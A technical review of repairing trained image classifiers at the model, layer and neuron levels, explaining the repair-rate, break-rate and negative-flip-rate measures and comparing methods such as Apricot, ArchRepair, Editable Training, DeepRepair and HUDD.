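# Repairing neural networks at the level of the model, the layer or the neuron, and what comparisons between the levels show

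## What is repaired, and how success and damage are measured

Neural network repair means correcting a trained neural network that makes a known kind of error. Training produces a network's behaviour by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network answers well on example data, so an engineer who finds a mistake has no faulty line of code to rewrite. The usual remedy is model-level repair, which trains the network again, on more data or with a changed objective, and allows every weight to change. Layer-level repair changes only one or a few layers, and neuron-level repair changes only selected neurons or single weights, in the hope that a smaller change will do less harm to what the network already gets right.

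Most of the evidence on how the levels compare comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests 16 repair methods from all three levels under a single setup. The study's measures need careful reading, because a method can correct a fifth of a network's mistakes and still leave the network less accurate than before.

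### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the products and another number called a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

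Image classifiers combine two kinds of layer, both described in *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022), which presents a neuron-level repair method. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, while in a convolutional layer each output depends on only a small region of the image. The weights of a convolutional layer are grouped into filters, small grids that slide across the image and each respond to one pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. Neuron-level repair includes changes to filters. The networks in the 16-method study range from LeNet5, with 8 layers, to DenseNet121, with 249.

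### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a wrong prediction, such as when a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. Group bias is an error rate that differs between groups of inputs, such as when a network that predicts gender from faces makes more mistakes on faces of one race. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted. For example, a digit classifier might work normally on most images but output "7" for any image with a small white square in the corner.

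A regression fault is an error that a newer version of a model makes but the older version did not. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that reads expense receipts with a text-recognition model and checks them against a list of fraudulent names such as "G00gle llc." An update raises the model's overall accuracy but makes it read the zeros in that name as letters, so the fraudulent receipt now passes the check.

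Regression faults are defined by comparing two models, and repair itself produces them, as does even plain retraining. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two ResNet152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other leaves accuracy unchanged but misclassifies 5.2% of all images that the first network got right.

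You and colleagues chose only methods designed to correct wrong predictions. They measured bias, regressions and weakness to deliberately perturbed inputs as side effects. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a method designed to reduce bias or remove backdoors would do so.

### The five datasets

MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of object. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. UTKFace has over 20,000 face images from the web, labelled with age, gender and race, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). The 16-method study uses race as the sensitive attribute for UTKFace, meaning a property that should not affect how well the network treats an input.

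CIFAR10S is a version of CIFAR-10 with colour as the sensitive attribute. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) built it in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* by turning part of the training set grey. In five classes 95% of the training images are in colour, and in the other five 95% are grey. The test set has every image in both versions. A network trained on the mixed images scored 89.0% on the colour test images, while a network trained only on grey images scored 93.0%. The first network had learned to use colour to predict the class, which didn't help at test time because colour was unrelated to class in the test set.

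The ordinary ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues reached 88.5% accuracy over both versions of the test set, while the ResNet18 that You and colleagues set out to repair started at 65.54%. Better initial training could therefore have avoided much of the CIFAR10S error in You and colleagues' comparison, so a gain there is weaker evidence about repairing a well-trained model.

### Counting what a repair fixes and what it breaks

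Take a test set of N inputs, separate from the data that guided the repair. Before the repair the network gets R of them right and W wrong. The repair fixes F of the wrong ones and breaks B of the right ones. Four measures follow:

- accuracy before the repair, A = R / N
- repair rate = F / W
- break rate = B / R
- negative flip rate = B / N

*Arachne* (2019), which introduced an early neuron-level method of the same name, defines the repair rate and break rate in this way, and Tokui and colleagues use the same pair. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate. The break rate and the negative flip rate divide the same number of broken inputs by different totals, so the negative flip rate equals A times the break rate. Srivastava and colleagues report one minus the break rate as backward trust compatibility. Researchers first proposed these measures for small classifiers but now use them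 well beyond that setting. *RepTran* (2026) applies repair and break rates to transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the negative flip rate to check that a model keeps its correct answers when it learns to decline unanswerable questions.

After the repair the network gets R + F − B inputs right. Divide by N, note that W / N is 1 − A, and the measures combine into one identity:

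new accuracy = A + (1 − A) × repair rate − negative flip rate

Apricot provides a worked case. It is a model-level method that trains extra copies of the network on subsets of the training data and moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that answer correctly. On CIFAR10S the network started at 65.54%, so 34.46% of the test inputs were wrong. Apricot had a repair rate of 2.62% and a negative flip rate of 1.33%:

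65.54 + 0.3446 × 2.62 − 1.33 = 65.11

You and colleagues report this accuracy. Apricot corrected enough test images to raise accuracy by about 0.90 points, but it caused enough new errors to lower it by 1.33 points, leaving the network slightly less accurate.

The 16-method study reports repair rates in the ordinary sense, as shares of the wrong inputs, but its printed formula mistakenly divides the fixed inputs by all N test inputs. Under that formula, the Apricot sum would come to 65.54 + 2.62 − 1.33 = 66.83, which is 1.72 points too high. On MNIST, Apricot's repair rate is 73.97%, but only 2.10% of the test inputs were wrong before repair, so the rate cannot be a share of all inputs. Treating it as a share of the wrong inputs gives 97.90 + 0.0210 × 73.97 − 0.39 = 99.06, which matches the reported gain of 1.18% relative to the old accuracy, or 1.16 percentage points.

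The study reports results for 63 cells, each representing one method run on one dataset. In 58 of them, the identity reproduces the reported accuracy to within 0.1 point. The exceptions are HybridRepair on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR10S, REASSURE on CIFAR-10, Editable Training on CIFAR10S, and INNER on ImageNet. The mismatch is large for HybridRepair on CIFAR10S, where the printed negative flip rate of 34.27% would put the new accuracy near 34%, but the reported accuracy is 65.10%. A rate of about 2.8% would fit. This cell would distort an average of the table's negative flip rates unless it is corrected or dropped.

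The same arithmetic works on results from another study. Tokui and colleagues applied NeuRecover to a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 80.88% and found a repair rate of 16.727% and a break rate of 4.081%. With A times the break rate in place of the negative flip rate, the identity gives an accuracy of 80.78% after repair, compared with the 80.79% they report.

The repair and break rates do not give the change in overall accuracy when the repair rate covers only some of the errors. *RepTran* counts only the misclassifications that the repair targets, and Tokui and colleagues do the same in an experiment on cats that a CIFAR-10 network misclassified as dogs. For one network, NeuRecover corrected 4.643% of roughly 339 targeted errors, about 16 images, and broke 0.489% of the inputs that had been classified correctly, about 40. Accuracy nevertheless rose by 0.333 percentage points, or 33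 images in 10,000, so the repair must also have corrected some 57 errors it did not target. A targeted repair rate should therefore be reported with the change in overall accuracy.

### The break-even point

A repair leaves accuracy unchanged when it fixes as many inputs as it breaks. This happens when the repair rate equals the negative flip rate divided by 1 − A, where A is the original network's accuracy. A more accurate network has fewer errors to fix, so a repair must fix a larger share of them to offset each input it breaks.

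| Dataset and network | Accuracy before repair | Repair rate needed to offset a negative flip rate of 1% | Repair rate needed to offset a break rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 97.90% | 47.6% | 46.6% |
| UTKFace, FaceNet | 90.33% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 86.22% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 71.70% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR10S, ResNet18 | 65.54% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

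One percentage point of negative flips means that the repair newly breaks 1% of the test images. On MNIST, that is 50 of 5,000 images. The test set has 105 misclassified images, so the repair must fix 50 of them, or about 48%, to keep accuracy unchanged. On ImageNet, one point is 250 of 25,000 images, but the test set has 7,075 misclassified images, so the repair needs to fix only about 3.5% of them.

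On MNIST, INNER, a neuron-level method, broke more predictions than it fixed. It fixed 21.90% of the errors, but with a negative flip rate of 1.77%, it needed to fix 84% to break even. Accuracy fell from 97.90% to about 96.6%. A repair rate is close to meaningless without the starting accuracy and a measure of damage, and a 20% repair rate on MNIST is not equivalent to 20% on ImageNet.

The starting accuracy also depends on how well the network was trained before the repair. Wang and colleagues reached 88.5% on CIFAR10S, and at that accuracy the break-even repair rate for one point of negative flips would be 8.7%, three times the figure in the table.

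Breaking even on accuracy is a lenient standard because it counts new and old mistakes equally. Tokui and colleagues argue that new mistakes are worse, because engineers in safety-critical work must judge whether each failure is acceptable, and new failures force them to do that work again. If breaking an input does twice as much harm as fixing one does good, the repair rate needed on MNIST to offset one point of negative flips doubles to 95%. If it does three times as much harm, the required rate exceeds 100%, which no repair can reach. *Arachne* uses a stricter test, counting a run as successful only if it fixes at least one input and breaks none.

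Two further measures help when accuracies are high or differ between studies. Srivastava and colleagues define backward error compatibility as the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. INNER has a low break rate on MNIST, keeping 98% of the originally right answers, but its backward error compatibility is only about 48%, so more than half of the repaired model's errors are new. Yan and colleagues define a relative negative flip rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the product of the old accuracy and the new error rate. That product is the negative flip rate expected if the new model's errors were independent of the old model's. For two separately trained ImageNet networks, each with an error rate of about 30%, the negative flip rate was 6.44% and the relative rate 30.48%.

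### Damage that accuracy does not register

A repair can leave accuracy unchanged while shifting errors from one group to another. The usual measure of this in the repair literature is the average absolute odds difference, or AAOD. It uses the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positive cases that the network labels positive, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of negative cases that it labels positive. On UTKFace, with gender as the prediction, one gender serves as the positive label. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the unprivileged and the privileged group:

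AAOD = ½ × ( |FPR₀ − FPR₁| + |TPR₀ − TPR₁| )

An AAOD of zero means that both rates are equal across the groups. The toolkit paper *AI Fairness 360* (2018) defines a signed version, in which a gap of +0.10 in one rate and −0.10 in the other average to zero, although the network treats the groups differently on both counts. AAOD uses absolute values, so it is 0.10 for the same network. For a dataset with ten classes, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) computes AAOD for each class against all the others and averages the ten results.

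You et al. report changes in AAOD as percentages of the starting value, which was about 0.020 on UTKFace and 0.319 on CIFAR10S. INNER lowered AAOD by 33.66% on UTKFace and by 8.23% on CIFAR10S. In absolute terms, those are reductions of about 0.007 and 0.026, so the gain in fairness was larger on CIFAR10S despite the smaller percentage.

The adversarial success rate measures robustness to small changes that an attacker computes in order to fool the network. The formula in the 16-method study is

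adversarial success rate = (inputs that are right as they stand and wrong once perturbed) / N

so that lower is better. By this formula the rate can never exceed the network's accuracy. In every CIFAR10S and ImageNet cell it does: after repair with Apricot, the CIFAR10S network has an accuracy of 65.11% and an adversarial success rate of 76.20%. Perhaps the calculation divided by the originally right inputs alone, or counted inputs that were wrong already as successes for the attacker. The published figures do not settle it. They can still rank methods on one dataset, provided the same calculation lies behind every cell. They cannot rank datasets, because the permitted size of the perturbation runs from 0.15 on MNIST down to 0.007 on ImageNet.

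For backdoors the measure is

backdoor success rate = (triggered inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's class) / (all triggered inputs)

where a triggered input is one to which the tester has added the attacker's pattern. Testers should leave out images that belong to the attacker's class anyway, since a healthy network would assign them there too. A good repair brings the rate down, but so does a ruinous one: a ten-class network that guessed at random would send only about a tenth of the triggered images to the attacker's class. The rate has to be read next to accuracy on clean images.

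## Deciding which level a method belongs to

Repair rates and negative flip rates are measured for one method on one network. To claim that one level beats another, researchers average these rates over every method with the same label, but they do not always agree on the labels. You et al. treat Apricot as a model-level method, while *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang et al., 2023) lists it as neuron-level. You et al. report an average negative flip rate of 1.94% for model-level methods and 1.72% for neuron-level ones. Moving Apricot's four results to the neuron-level group would change those averages to about 1.88% and 1.78%, roughly halving the gap.

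### The three levels and the assumptions behind them

You et al. take the three levels from a 2023 survey by Zhen Liang and colleagues, *Survey on Repair Strategies for Deep Neural Network*. Each level is based on an assumption about the cause of the errors. Model-level repair assumes that the training data lacked some kind of input, or that the model failed to learn it, so the engineer adds or selects data and retrains the model. Layer-level repair assumes that a particular layer learned badly or that the network's structure is unsuitable. Neuron-level repair assumes that a small number of badly trained neurons cause the errors, and the engineer must find these neurons before changing them.

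A successful repair does not confirm its assumption about what caused the errors. For example, changing one layer may correct errors that came from missing data.

The 16-method study began with a literature search that found 36 methods for correcting wrong predictions. You et al. left out tools that debug training code.

| Level | Methods found | Methods tested | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 11 | 6 | Apricot, DeepRepair, HUDD |
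| Layer | 11 | 2 | REASSURE, 3M-DNN, ArchRepair (not tested) |
| Neuron | 14 | 8 | Arachne, NeuRecover, INNER |

One of the 20 untested methods was excluded because it was too old, and the other 19 because they had neither open code nor a reproducible method. Nine of the 11 layer-level methods went untested, more than at either of the other levels. The layer-level averages come from the other two, 3M-DNN and REASSURE, and REASSURE ran on only two of the five datasets.

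Other papers divide the same methods differently. *QNNRepair* (2023) and *PRUNE* (2025) separate retraining, direct changes to weights, and the addition of new parts to the network. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) separates repairs to the training program, to the data and to the trained model. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) uses only two groups, retraining and fine-tuning, although its lead author, Liang, also led the survey that the three levels come from.

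A method can therefore have several correct labels. PRDNN is classed as layer-level by You and colleagues, but *QNNRepair* places it among methods that add repair units. Both labels fit because PRDNN first builds a new form of the network and then repairs a layer of it. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced PRDNN, shows that repairing any single layer in this form reduces to a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a solver can handle exactly.

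The term "fine-tuning" is especially ambiguous. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, it means gradient descent on a small set of faulty inputs, which may change every weight. Liang and colleagues use it for any change to a chosen subset of the weights, even without gradient descent. Readers need to know which sense applies to interpret a claim that fine-tuning beats retraining.

### Diagnosis, movable weights and procedure

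Much of the disagreement goes away if three questions are kept apart: where the method looks for the fault, which weights it may change, and how it sets their new values. Qi and colleagues write repair as two steps:

W* = Locator(network, repair data)

Ŵ* = the values of W* that minimise J(network, repair data)

Here W* is the set of weights to change and J is a measure of error. If W* contains every weight and J is the ordinary training loss on enlarged data, the formula describes DeepRepair, a model-level method. The formula also describes Arachne, which ranks single weights to locate the ones to change and then searches for better values.

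The formula assumes that a method changes the same weights it identifies as faulty, but some methods do not. HUDD makes heatmaps of the network's internal activity on failing images, groups similar heatmaps, and uses the groups to pick images for retraining, which can change every weight. RUNNER, a fairness method, similarly diagnoses unfair neurons but repairs the network by retraining, according to *深度学习模型公平性修复* (张, 2025), a set of slides on fairness repair.

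Methods that change the same weights can also differ in procedure. *RepTran* describes three versions of PRoViT, a method for image transformers, all of which change only the final layer. The first solves a linear program, the second trains the layer until it classifies the whole repair set correctly, and the third trains it for a single pass and then uses the solver to correct the remaining errors. Because all three work at the same level, any difference in their results would be due to the procedure.

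| Method | Level in You et al. | Where it looks for the fault | What it may change | How it sets new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD | Model | Heatmaps of failing inputs | Every weight | Retraining on selected data |
| BIRDNN, retraining version | Model | Outputs on faulty inputs | Every weight | Gradient descent |
| ArchRepair | Layer | Neurons, counted by block | Weights and structure of one block | Gradient descent |
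| REASSURE | Layer | Region around each faulty input | An added patch network | Linear programming |
| NNrepair | Neuron | Weights | Weights within one chosen layer | Constraint solving |
| BIRDNN, fine-tuning version | Neuron | Neurons | Weights of chosen neurons | Search |
| RepTran | Not listed | Neurons and single weights | Single weights | Search |
| PRoViT | Not listed | Always the final layer | The final layer | Solver, gradient descent or both |
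| Voting between models | Not listed | Nowhere | No weights | None |

### ArchRepair and the block level

Modern image classifiers often consist of blocks, groups of adjacent layers that repeat with small variations. With ArchRepair, Qi and colleagues propose the block as a level of its own, between the layer and the whole network. However, You and colleagues classify ArchRepair as layer-level repair, which is reasonable because a block is a few layers.

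ArchRepair first gives each neuron a suspicion score, which rises if the neuron is active more often on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, and then adjusts the score using the gradient of the loss. It targets the block with the most high-scoring neurons and changes that block's structure as well as its weights, choosing among six kinds of operation for each connection, including no connection. When Qi and colleagues repaired each of the four blocks of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in turn, repairing the block with the most high-scoring neurons gave the highest accuracy.

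Before building the tool, they ran a simpler experiment that is more useful for comparing levels. They used 100 misclassified test images to find the neuron, layer or block with the largest gradient, then trained only that part for 100 passes over the training data. They also trained the whole network in the same way. Because the data and procedure stayed the same, the results mainly reflect which weights training could change.

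| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | One neuron | One layer | One block | Whole network | Time saved by block over whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 85.18% | 85.16% | 85.19% | 85.73% | 48% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.17% | 85.23% | 85.24% | 85.24% | 84.80% | 31% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 85.39% | 85.41% | 85.47% | 87.43% | 28% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 45.15% | 45.23% | 45.23% | 45.30% | 45.52% | 22% |
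| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.26% | 46.17% | 46.24% | 46.27% | 46.41% | 23% |
| ResNet-101, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.14% | 46.14% | 46.15% | 46.22% | 46.55% | 25% |

Training the whole network gave the best accuracy in five of the six cases and the worst in the sixth. Its average gain was 0.57 percentage points, though more than half of the total gain came from ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10. The average gain was 0.11 points for a block, 0.07 for a layer and 0.05 for a neuron. The difference between the block and the layer is about four images in a test set of 10,000, and Qi and colleagues report averages of five runs without their spread, so I would not rank the three smaller levels on this evidence.

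Block-level repair is also a weaker compromise on time than the paper suggests. Qi and colleagues say it takes under 500 seconds longer than neuron-level and layer-level repair, but in their own results for ResNet-101 it takes about 2,200 seconds longer than layer-level repair on CIFAR-10 and 6,300 seconds longer on Tiny-ImageNet. The experiment also does not measure how many inputs the model classified correctly before the repair but gets wrong after it, so it cannot test the main argument for small changes, that they do less damage.

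Qi and colleagues compared the full ArchRepair tool with six other methods on six networks and four datasets, and ArchRepair had the highest accuracy in 16 of the 24 combinations. DeepRepair had the highest in seven of the other eight, and ArchRepair's accuracy was on average 0.37 points higher than DeepRepair's. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the repair level, because only ArchRepair could redesign part of the network.

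The size of the gains is also in doubt. Each repair used 1,000 misclassified test images, which Qi and colleagues say they excluded from the evaluation. ResNet-18 started at 85.00% on CIFAR-10, or 1,500 errors in 10,000 images. Without 1,000 of those errors, the unrepaired network would score 94.4%, but the reported accuracy after ArchRepair is only 88.53%. The scores probably cover the whole test set, in which case the gain of 353 images could come entirely from images used in the repair. All seven methods had the same settings, so the ranking may be less affected than the gains.

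The reported time for a repair depends on what is counted as well as on the method's level. Qi and colleagues report 3 hours 9 minutes for Apricot on a VGG-16 network and CIFAR-10, and 18 hours 15 minutes for ArchRepair. In another study, You and colleagues report 227 hours for Apricot on the same kind of network and dataset. They attribute the long time to the 20 extra networks that Apricot trains, and Qi and colleagues may not have counted that training.

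### Methods that fit two levels, or none

NNrepair and RepTran both change weights within a limited part of the network. NNrepair picks one layer and uses a solver to find new weights there, so it is closer to PRDNN than one would expect from its neuron-level label. RepTran scores individual weights in the feed-forward part of a transformer, a pair of fully connected layers, and changes only those with the highest scores. It belongs at the neuron level even though the weights it scores are all in one small part of the network.

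BIRDNN, the tool of Liang and colleagues, needs two labels because it has two versions. One gives each faulty input a new target, based on nearby outputs that are correct, and retrains the network. The other compares neurons' activity on faulty and correct inputs and changes the weights of the neurons that differ most, either across several layers or within one. The list by You and colleagues has a separate entry for each version, so its 36 entries describe 35 tools.

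Liang and colleagues tested both versions of the tool on three small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 13,350 parameters. Both versions removed every sampled violation of the safety rules without measurable loss of performance elsewhere. Changing ten neurons took 16 to 17 seconds on each network. Retraining was slower on two of them, at 87 and 175 seconds, but faster on the third, at 1.3 seconds.

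REASSURE raises a different problem, because it leaves the existing weights alone and adds a small patch network that acts only in the region of inputs around the fault. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), which introduced it, points out that modifying weights can change a network's behaviour globally. A single weight may affect the output for every image, even those unrelated to the fault. So a repair that changes few weights can still have wide effects, and the three levels describe only the number and position of the weights.

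Voting between models belongs to none of the three levels because it doesn't change any weights. You et al. combined the predictions of the original and repaired networks to try to limit the side effects of repair. Soft voting averages the two networks' confidence scores. Hard voting takes the most common label and settles ties in favor of the more confident network. With only two networks, every disagreement is a tie, so hard voting always picks the more confident network's label. Either way, both networks must run on each input.

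### How the levels cross with the stages of fairness methods

Fairness researchers usually sort methods by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training objective or procedure, and post-processing works on a trained model or its predictions. This is a different distinction from the three levels, which sort methods by whether they repair the network at the level of the model, the layer or the neuron.

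DeepRepair and Editable Training are both model-level. DeepRepair creates new training images that resemble the failures, which is pre-processing, while Editable Training changes the objective, which is in-processing. INNER also uses a special objective, but applies it to selected neurons. Post-processing methods also differ in level. CARE searches for new weights for selected neurons, PRoViT's solver version changes a final layer, and voting changes neither network.

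A comparison of stages does not by itself show which level of repair works better. If a study finds that in-processing beats post-processing, the cause may be the training objective, the number of weights changed, or both.

### Placing a new method

The most useful way to decide a method's level is by which weights it may change, because this is the easiest to check and is what the argument about small and large repairs is about.

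1. Compare the network before and after the repair. If no weight or structure has changed and only the predictions are combined or adjusted, the method is post-processing and has no level.
2. If every weight may move, call it model-level, even if the method first identified suspicious neurons.
3. If it commits to one or a few layers, or adds structure around them, call it layer-level. Record any added structure, since it may affect inputs differently from a change to existing weights.
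4. If it ranks neurons, filters or single weights and changes only the chosen ones, call it neuron-level, even if they all lie in one layer.
5. Label each version of a method separately, and write down the diagnosis and the procedure next to the level.

By these rules, Apricot is model-level, ArchRepair and NNrepair are layer-level, and RepTran is neuron-level. When two methods differ in procedure as well as level, a difference in their results is not enough to show the effect of level.

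## Repairing the whole model through data and retraining

The six model-level methods in the 16-method study differ mainly in how they identify what the training data or objective lacked, and in how much they change the network's weights.

### The general procedure

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual routine at IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for cars. One of its products uses neural networks to detect a driver's gaze direction from camera images.

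1. Collect new images, usually from the field, where a network trained on simulated images tends to fail.
2. Label them by hand.
3. Run the network on them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
4. Duplicate the failing images at random until there are enough to influence training.
5. Continue training from the existing weights, then measure accuracy on a test set.

If the training produces several candidate networks, the engineer should choose between them on separate validation images, because choosing on the test set makes the chosen network look better than it is.

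Most of the labelling effort in this routine goes to images that the network already gets right, and the routine can miss rare failures. For example, IEE's simulator produces few images of a head turned fully to one side, where one eye is barely visible. A network can therefore score well on simulated test images and still fail when the driver turns to look out of the window.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, write the general problem as

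θ* = the weights θ that minimise the average of J(φ_θ(X), y), for (X, y) drawn from T(Dᵗ, Dᶜ)

where φ_θ is the network, J is the loss, Dᵗ is the training data, Dᶜ is the set of collected failures and T is a rule for combining the two. The simplest rule is to train on the failures alone, but this overfits: the network learns those few images and gets worse on ordinary ones. FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and HybridRepair are all better choices of T. Editable Training changes J, and Apricot adjusts the weights directly between rounds of training.

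### Apricot

According to Zhang and Chan (2019), *Apricot* uses extra copies of the network because a copy trained on only part of the data may correctly classify an image that the full network gets wrong. *Plum* (Zhang and Chan, 2021) restates the method.

1. Copy the network at an early stage of its training, and train each copy on a different subset of the data. In their experiments each subset is a fifth of the training set, and the subsets overlap.
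2. For a training image that the network misclassifies, split the copies into those that get it right and those that get it wrong.
3. For each layer, average the weights of the correct copies to get A, and those of the wrong copies to get B.
4. Update the layer's weights L by one of three rules, where α and β are small learning rates.
5. Train the adjusted network on the full training set for a few passes, and go on to the next misclassified image.

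The three rules are:

- L ← L + αA
- L ← L + αA − βB
- L ← L − βB

The 2019 abstract describes the update as a move towards the correct copies, away from the wrong ones, or both. The first rule can instead move a weight away from the correct copies. If a weight L is 1.0, the correct copies' average A is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the rule raises the weight to 1.05, further from 0.5. L + α(A − L) would move it towards the correct copies. The second rule is easier to justify because, with equal rates, it becomes L + α(A − B), which moves the weight in the direction from the wrong copies' average B to the correct copies' average A.

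On five CIFAR-10 networks, the three rules raised test accuracy by an average of 2.28%, 2.36% and 0.90%. These figures come from the best of five runs, picked by test accuracy, so they overstate the gain a user should expect. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training in step 5. A control with the same extra training and no weight adjustment would separate the two effects.

### Editable Training

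Editable Training prepares a network so that an engineer can later correct a single mistake quickly. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, define an edit as a change of the weights from θ to θ̂ that satisfies a constraint. To give image x the label y_ref, the constraint is

l(θ̂) = max over y of log p(y | x, θ̂) − log p(y_ref | x, θ̂) ≤ 0

which holds when no label has a higher probability than y_ref. The editor is ordinary gradient descent: it repeatedly replaces θ with θ − α∇l(θ) until the constraint holds or it has taken k steps.

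The training procedure practises such edits. It takes an image, assigns it a random label, carries out the edit, and then updates the original, unedited weights to reduce

Obj(θ) = L_base(θ) + c_edit × max(0, l(Edit(θ))) + c_loc × E[ KL( p(y | x, θ) ‖ p(y | x, Edit(θ)) ) ]

L_base is the ordinary training loss. The second term penalises edits that are unfinished after k steps. The third penalises edits that change the network's predictions on other images, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants c_edit and c_loc weight these two penalties. Gradient descent can optimise the whole loss because every step of the editor is differentiable.

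A single edit to an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 changed its CIFAR-10 test error by an average of 1.77 percentage points. Editable Training reduced this change to 0.86 points, and the test error before any edit stayed at about 6.3%, but training took about 2.5 times as long. Changes in overall error can miss new mistakes if the edit also corrects old ones.

Sinitsin and colleagues also edited the ordinary network while allowing different sets of weights to change, and found that the best level to edit depended on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, editing the whole network did the least damage, at 3.8 points, compared with 4.76 to 18.3 for each of the four main groups of layers. With RMSProp, a variant that scales the step for each weight, editing only the third group did the least damage, at 1.77 points, compared with 2.29 for the whole network.

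A lighter version of Editable Training for large networks starts from a trained network and replaces L_base with a penalty for departing from that network's predictions. On ImageNet, this training took under 48 hours on one graphics card, and each later edit took less than 150 milliseconds. But *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) points out that Editable Training uses a lot of memory and cannot guarantee that the prepared network will make the same predictions as the original. The preparation can therefore cause regression faults before anyone edits the network.

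### FSGMix and DeepRepair

Augmentation adds altered copies of training images, such as rotated or blurred ones, to the training set. FSGMix and DeepRepair both use failures to choose the alterations. According to You and colleagues, FSGMix takes a small sample of failing images, estimates the distribution they come from, and sets the strength of its alterations to match. It then makes two altered versions of every training image and fine-tunes the network on the larger set.

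DeepRepair is designed for networks that meet fog, blur or noise after deployment. It sorts the failing images into clusters and uses style transfer, which redraws one image with the look of another, to give clean training images the look of the failures. A training photograph of a dog becomes a foggy photograph of a dog, with its label still correct. DeepRepair may then apply ordinary alterations such as rotation, and it blends the result with the original image. It makes two altered versions, X₁ and X₂, of each image X and minimises

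J(φ_θ(X), y) + λ × JS( φ_θ(X), φ_θ(X₁), φ_θ(X₂) )

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is small when the network gives similar predictions for all three images.

The clustering is supposed to favour typical failures, but the sampling formula, as written, is close to picking images uniformly at random within each cluster. An image at distance d from the centre has a weight proportional to 1 − d/Σd, where Σd is the sum of the distances for all images in the cluster. In the experiments, 1,000 failures form five clusters of about 200 images each. In a cluster of that size, an image at the centre has a weight of 1, one at the average distance 0.995, and one at twice that distance 0.99.

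Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. For each kind, they used 1,000 failures to guide the repair and the rest to measure it. On the weakest of three networks, DeepRepair beat AugMix, a general augmentation method, for every kind of corruption. On the strongest, AugMix did slightly better for several kinds, so modelling the failures added less when the architecture was good.

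### HUDD and HybridRepair

HUDD is meant to reduce the labelling in the general procedure. For each failing image, it traces the network's output score back through the layers and gives every neuron a share of the relevance:

relevance of neuron i = Σ over neurons l in the next layer of ( z_il / Σ_m z_ml ) × relevance of l

where z_il is the contribution of neuron i to neuron l, and m runs over all the neurons in i's layer. The relevance scores of a layer form a heatmap. HUDD computes the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failing images and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Fahmy and colleagues had between 506 and 5,371 failing images per network and ended up with 11 to 20 clusters.

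Engineers look at a few images from each cluster to see what they have in common, such as a turned head. HUDD then searches a pool of unlabelled images for ones close to the clusters, and the engineers label only those before retraining. Across six networks, the largest gain in accuracy was 30.24 percentage points.

Comparing the heatmaps takes a lot of computation, because 5,371 failures make 14.4 million pairs and a heatmap can have more than 43,000 entries. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), which presents a successor to HUDD, identifies this problem and instead uses features extracted by transfer learning. Clustering also cannot reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the test images.

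HybridRepair, as You et al. describe it, selects unlabelled images where the training data are sparse, has people label them, and then fine-tunes the model on them. In experiments by You et al., HybridRepair and Apricot corrected largely different images, which suggests that the two methods address different faults and might work better together.

All six methods date from 2019 to 2022. The newest model-level methods in You and colleagues' literature search are MetaRepair (2024), which learns from earlier repairs, and the retraining version of BIRDNN (2025). The researchers tested neither, so their model-level results cover only older methods.

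### Light fine-tuning and heavy retraining

| Method | What it changes | Images needed beyond the training set | Group in You et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | Weights, then further training | None | Retraining |
| Editable Training | Objective | None | Retraining |
| HUDD | Choice of retraining images | Failures and a pool of new images | Retraining |
| FSGMix | Augmentation | A few failures | Fine-tuning |
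| DeepRepair | Augmentation | Failures | Fine-tuning |
| HybridRepair | Newly labelled images | A pool of unlabelled images | Fine-tuning |

You et al. found that the retraining group generally corrected more errors and caused more regression faults. They attribute both to larger changes in the model. An average over all six methods therefore combines two groups that behave differently, and a claim about "model-level repair" may hold for only one of them.

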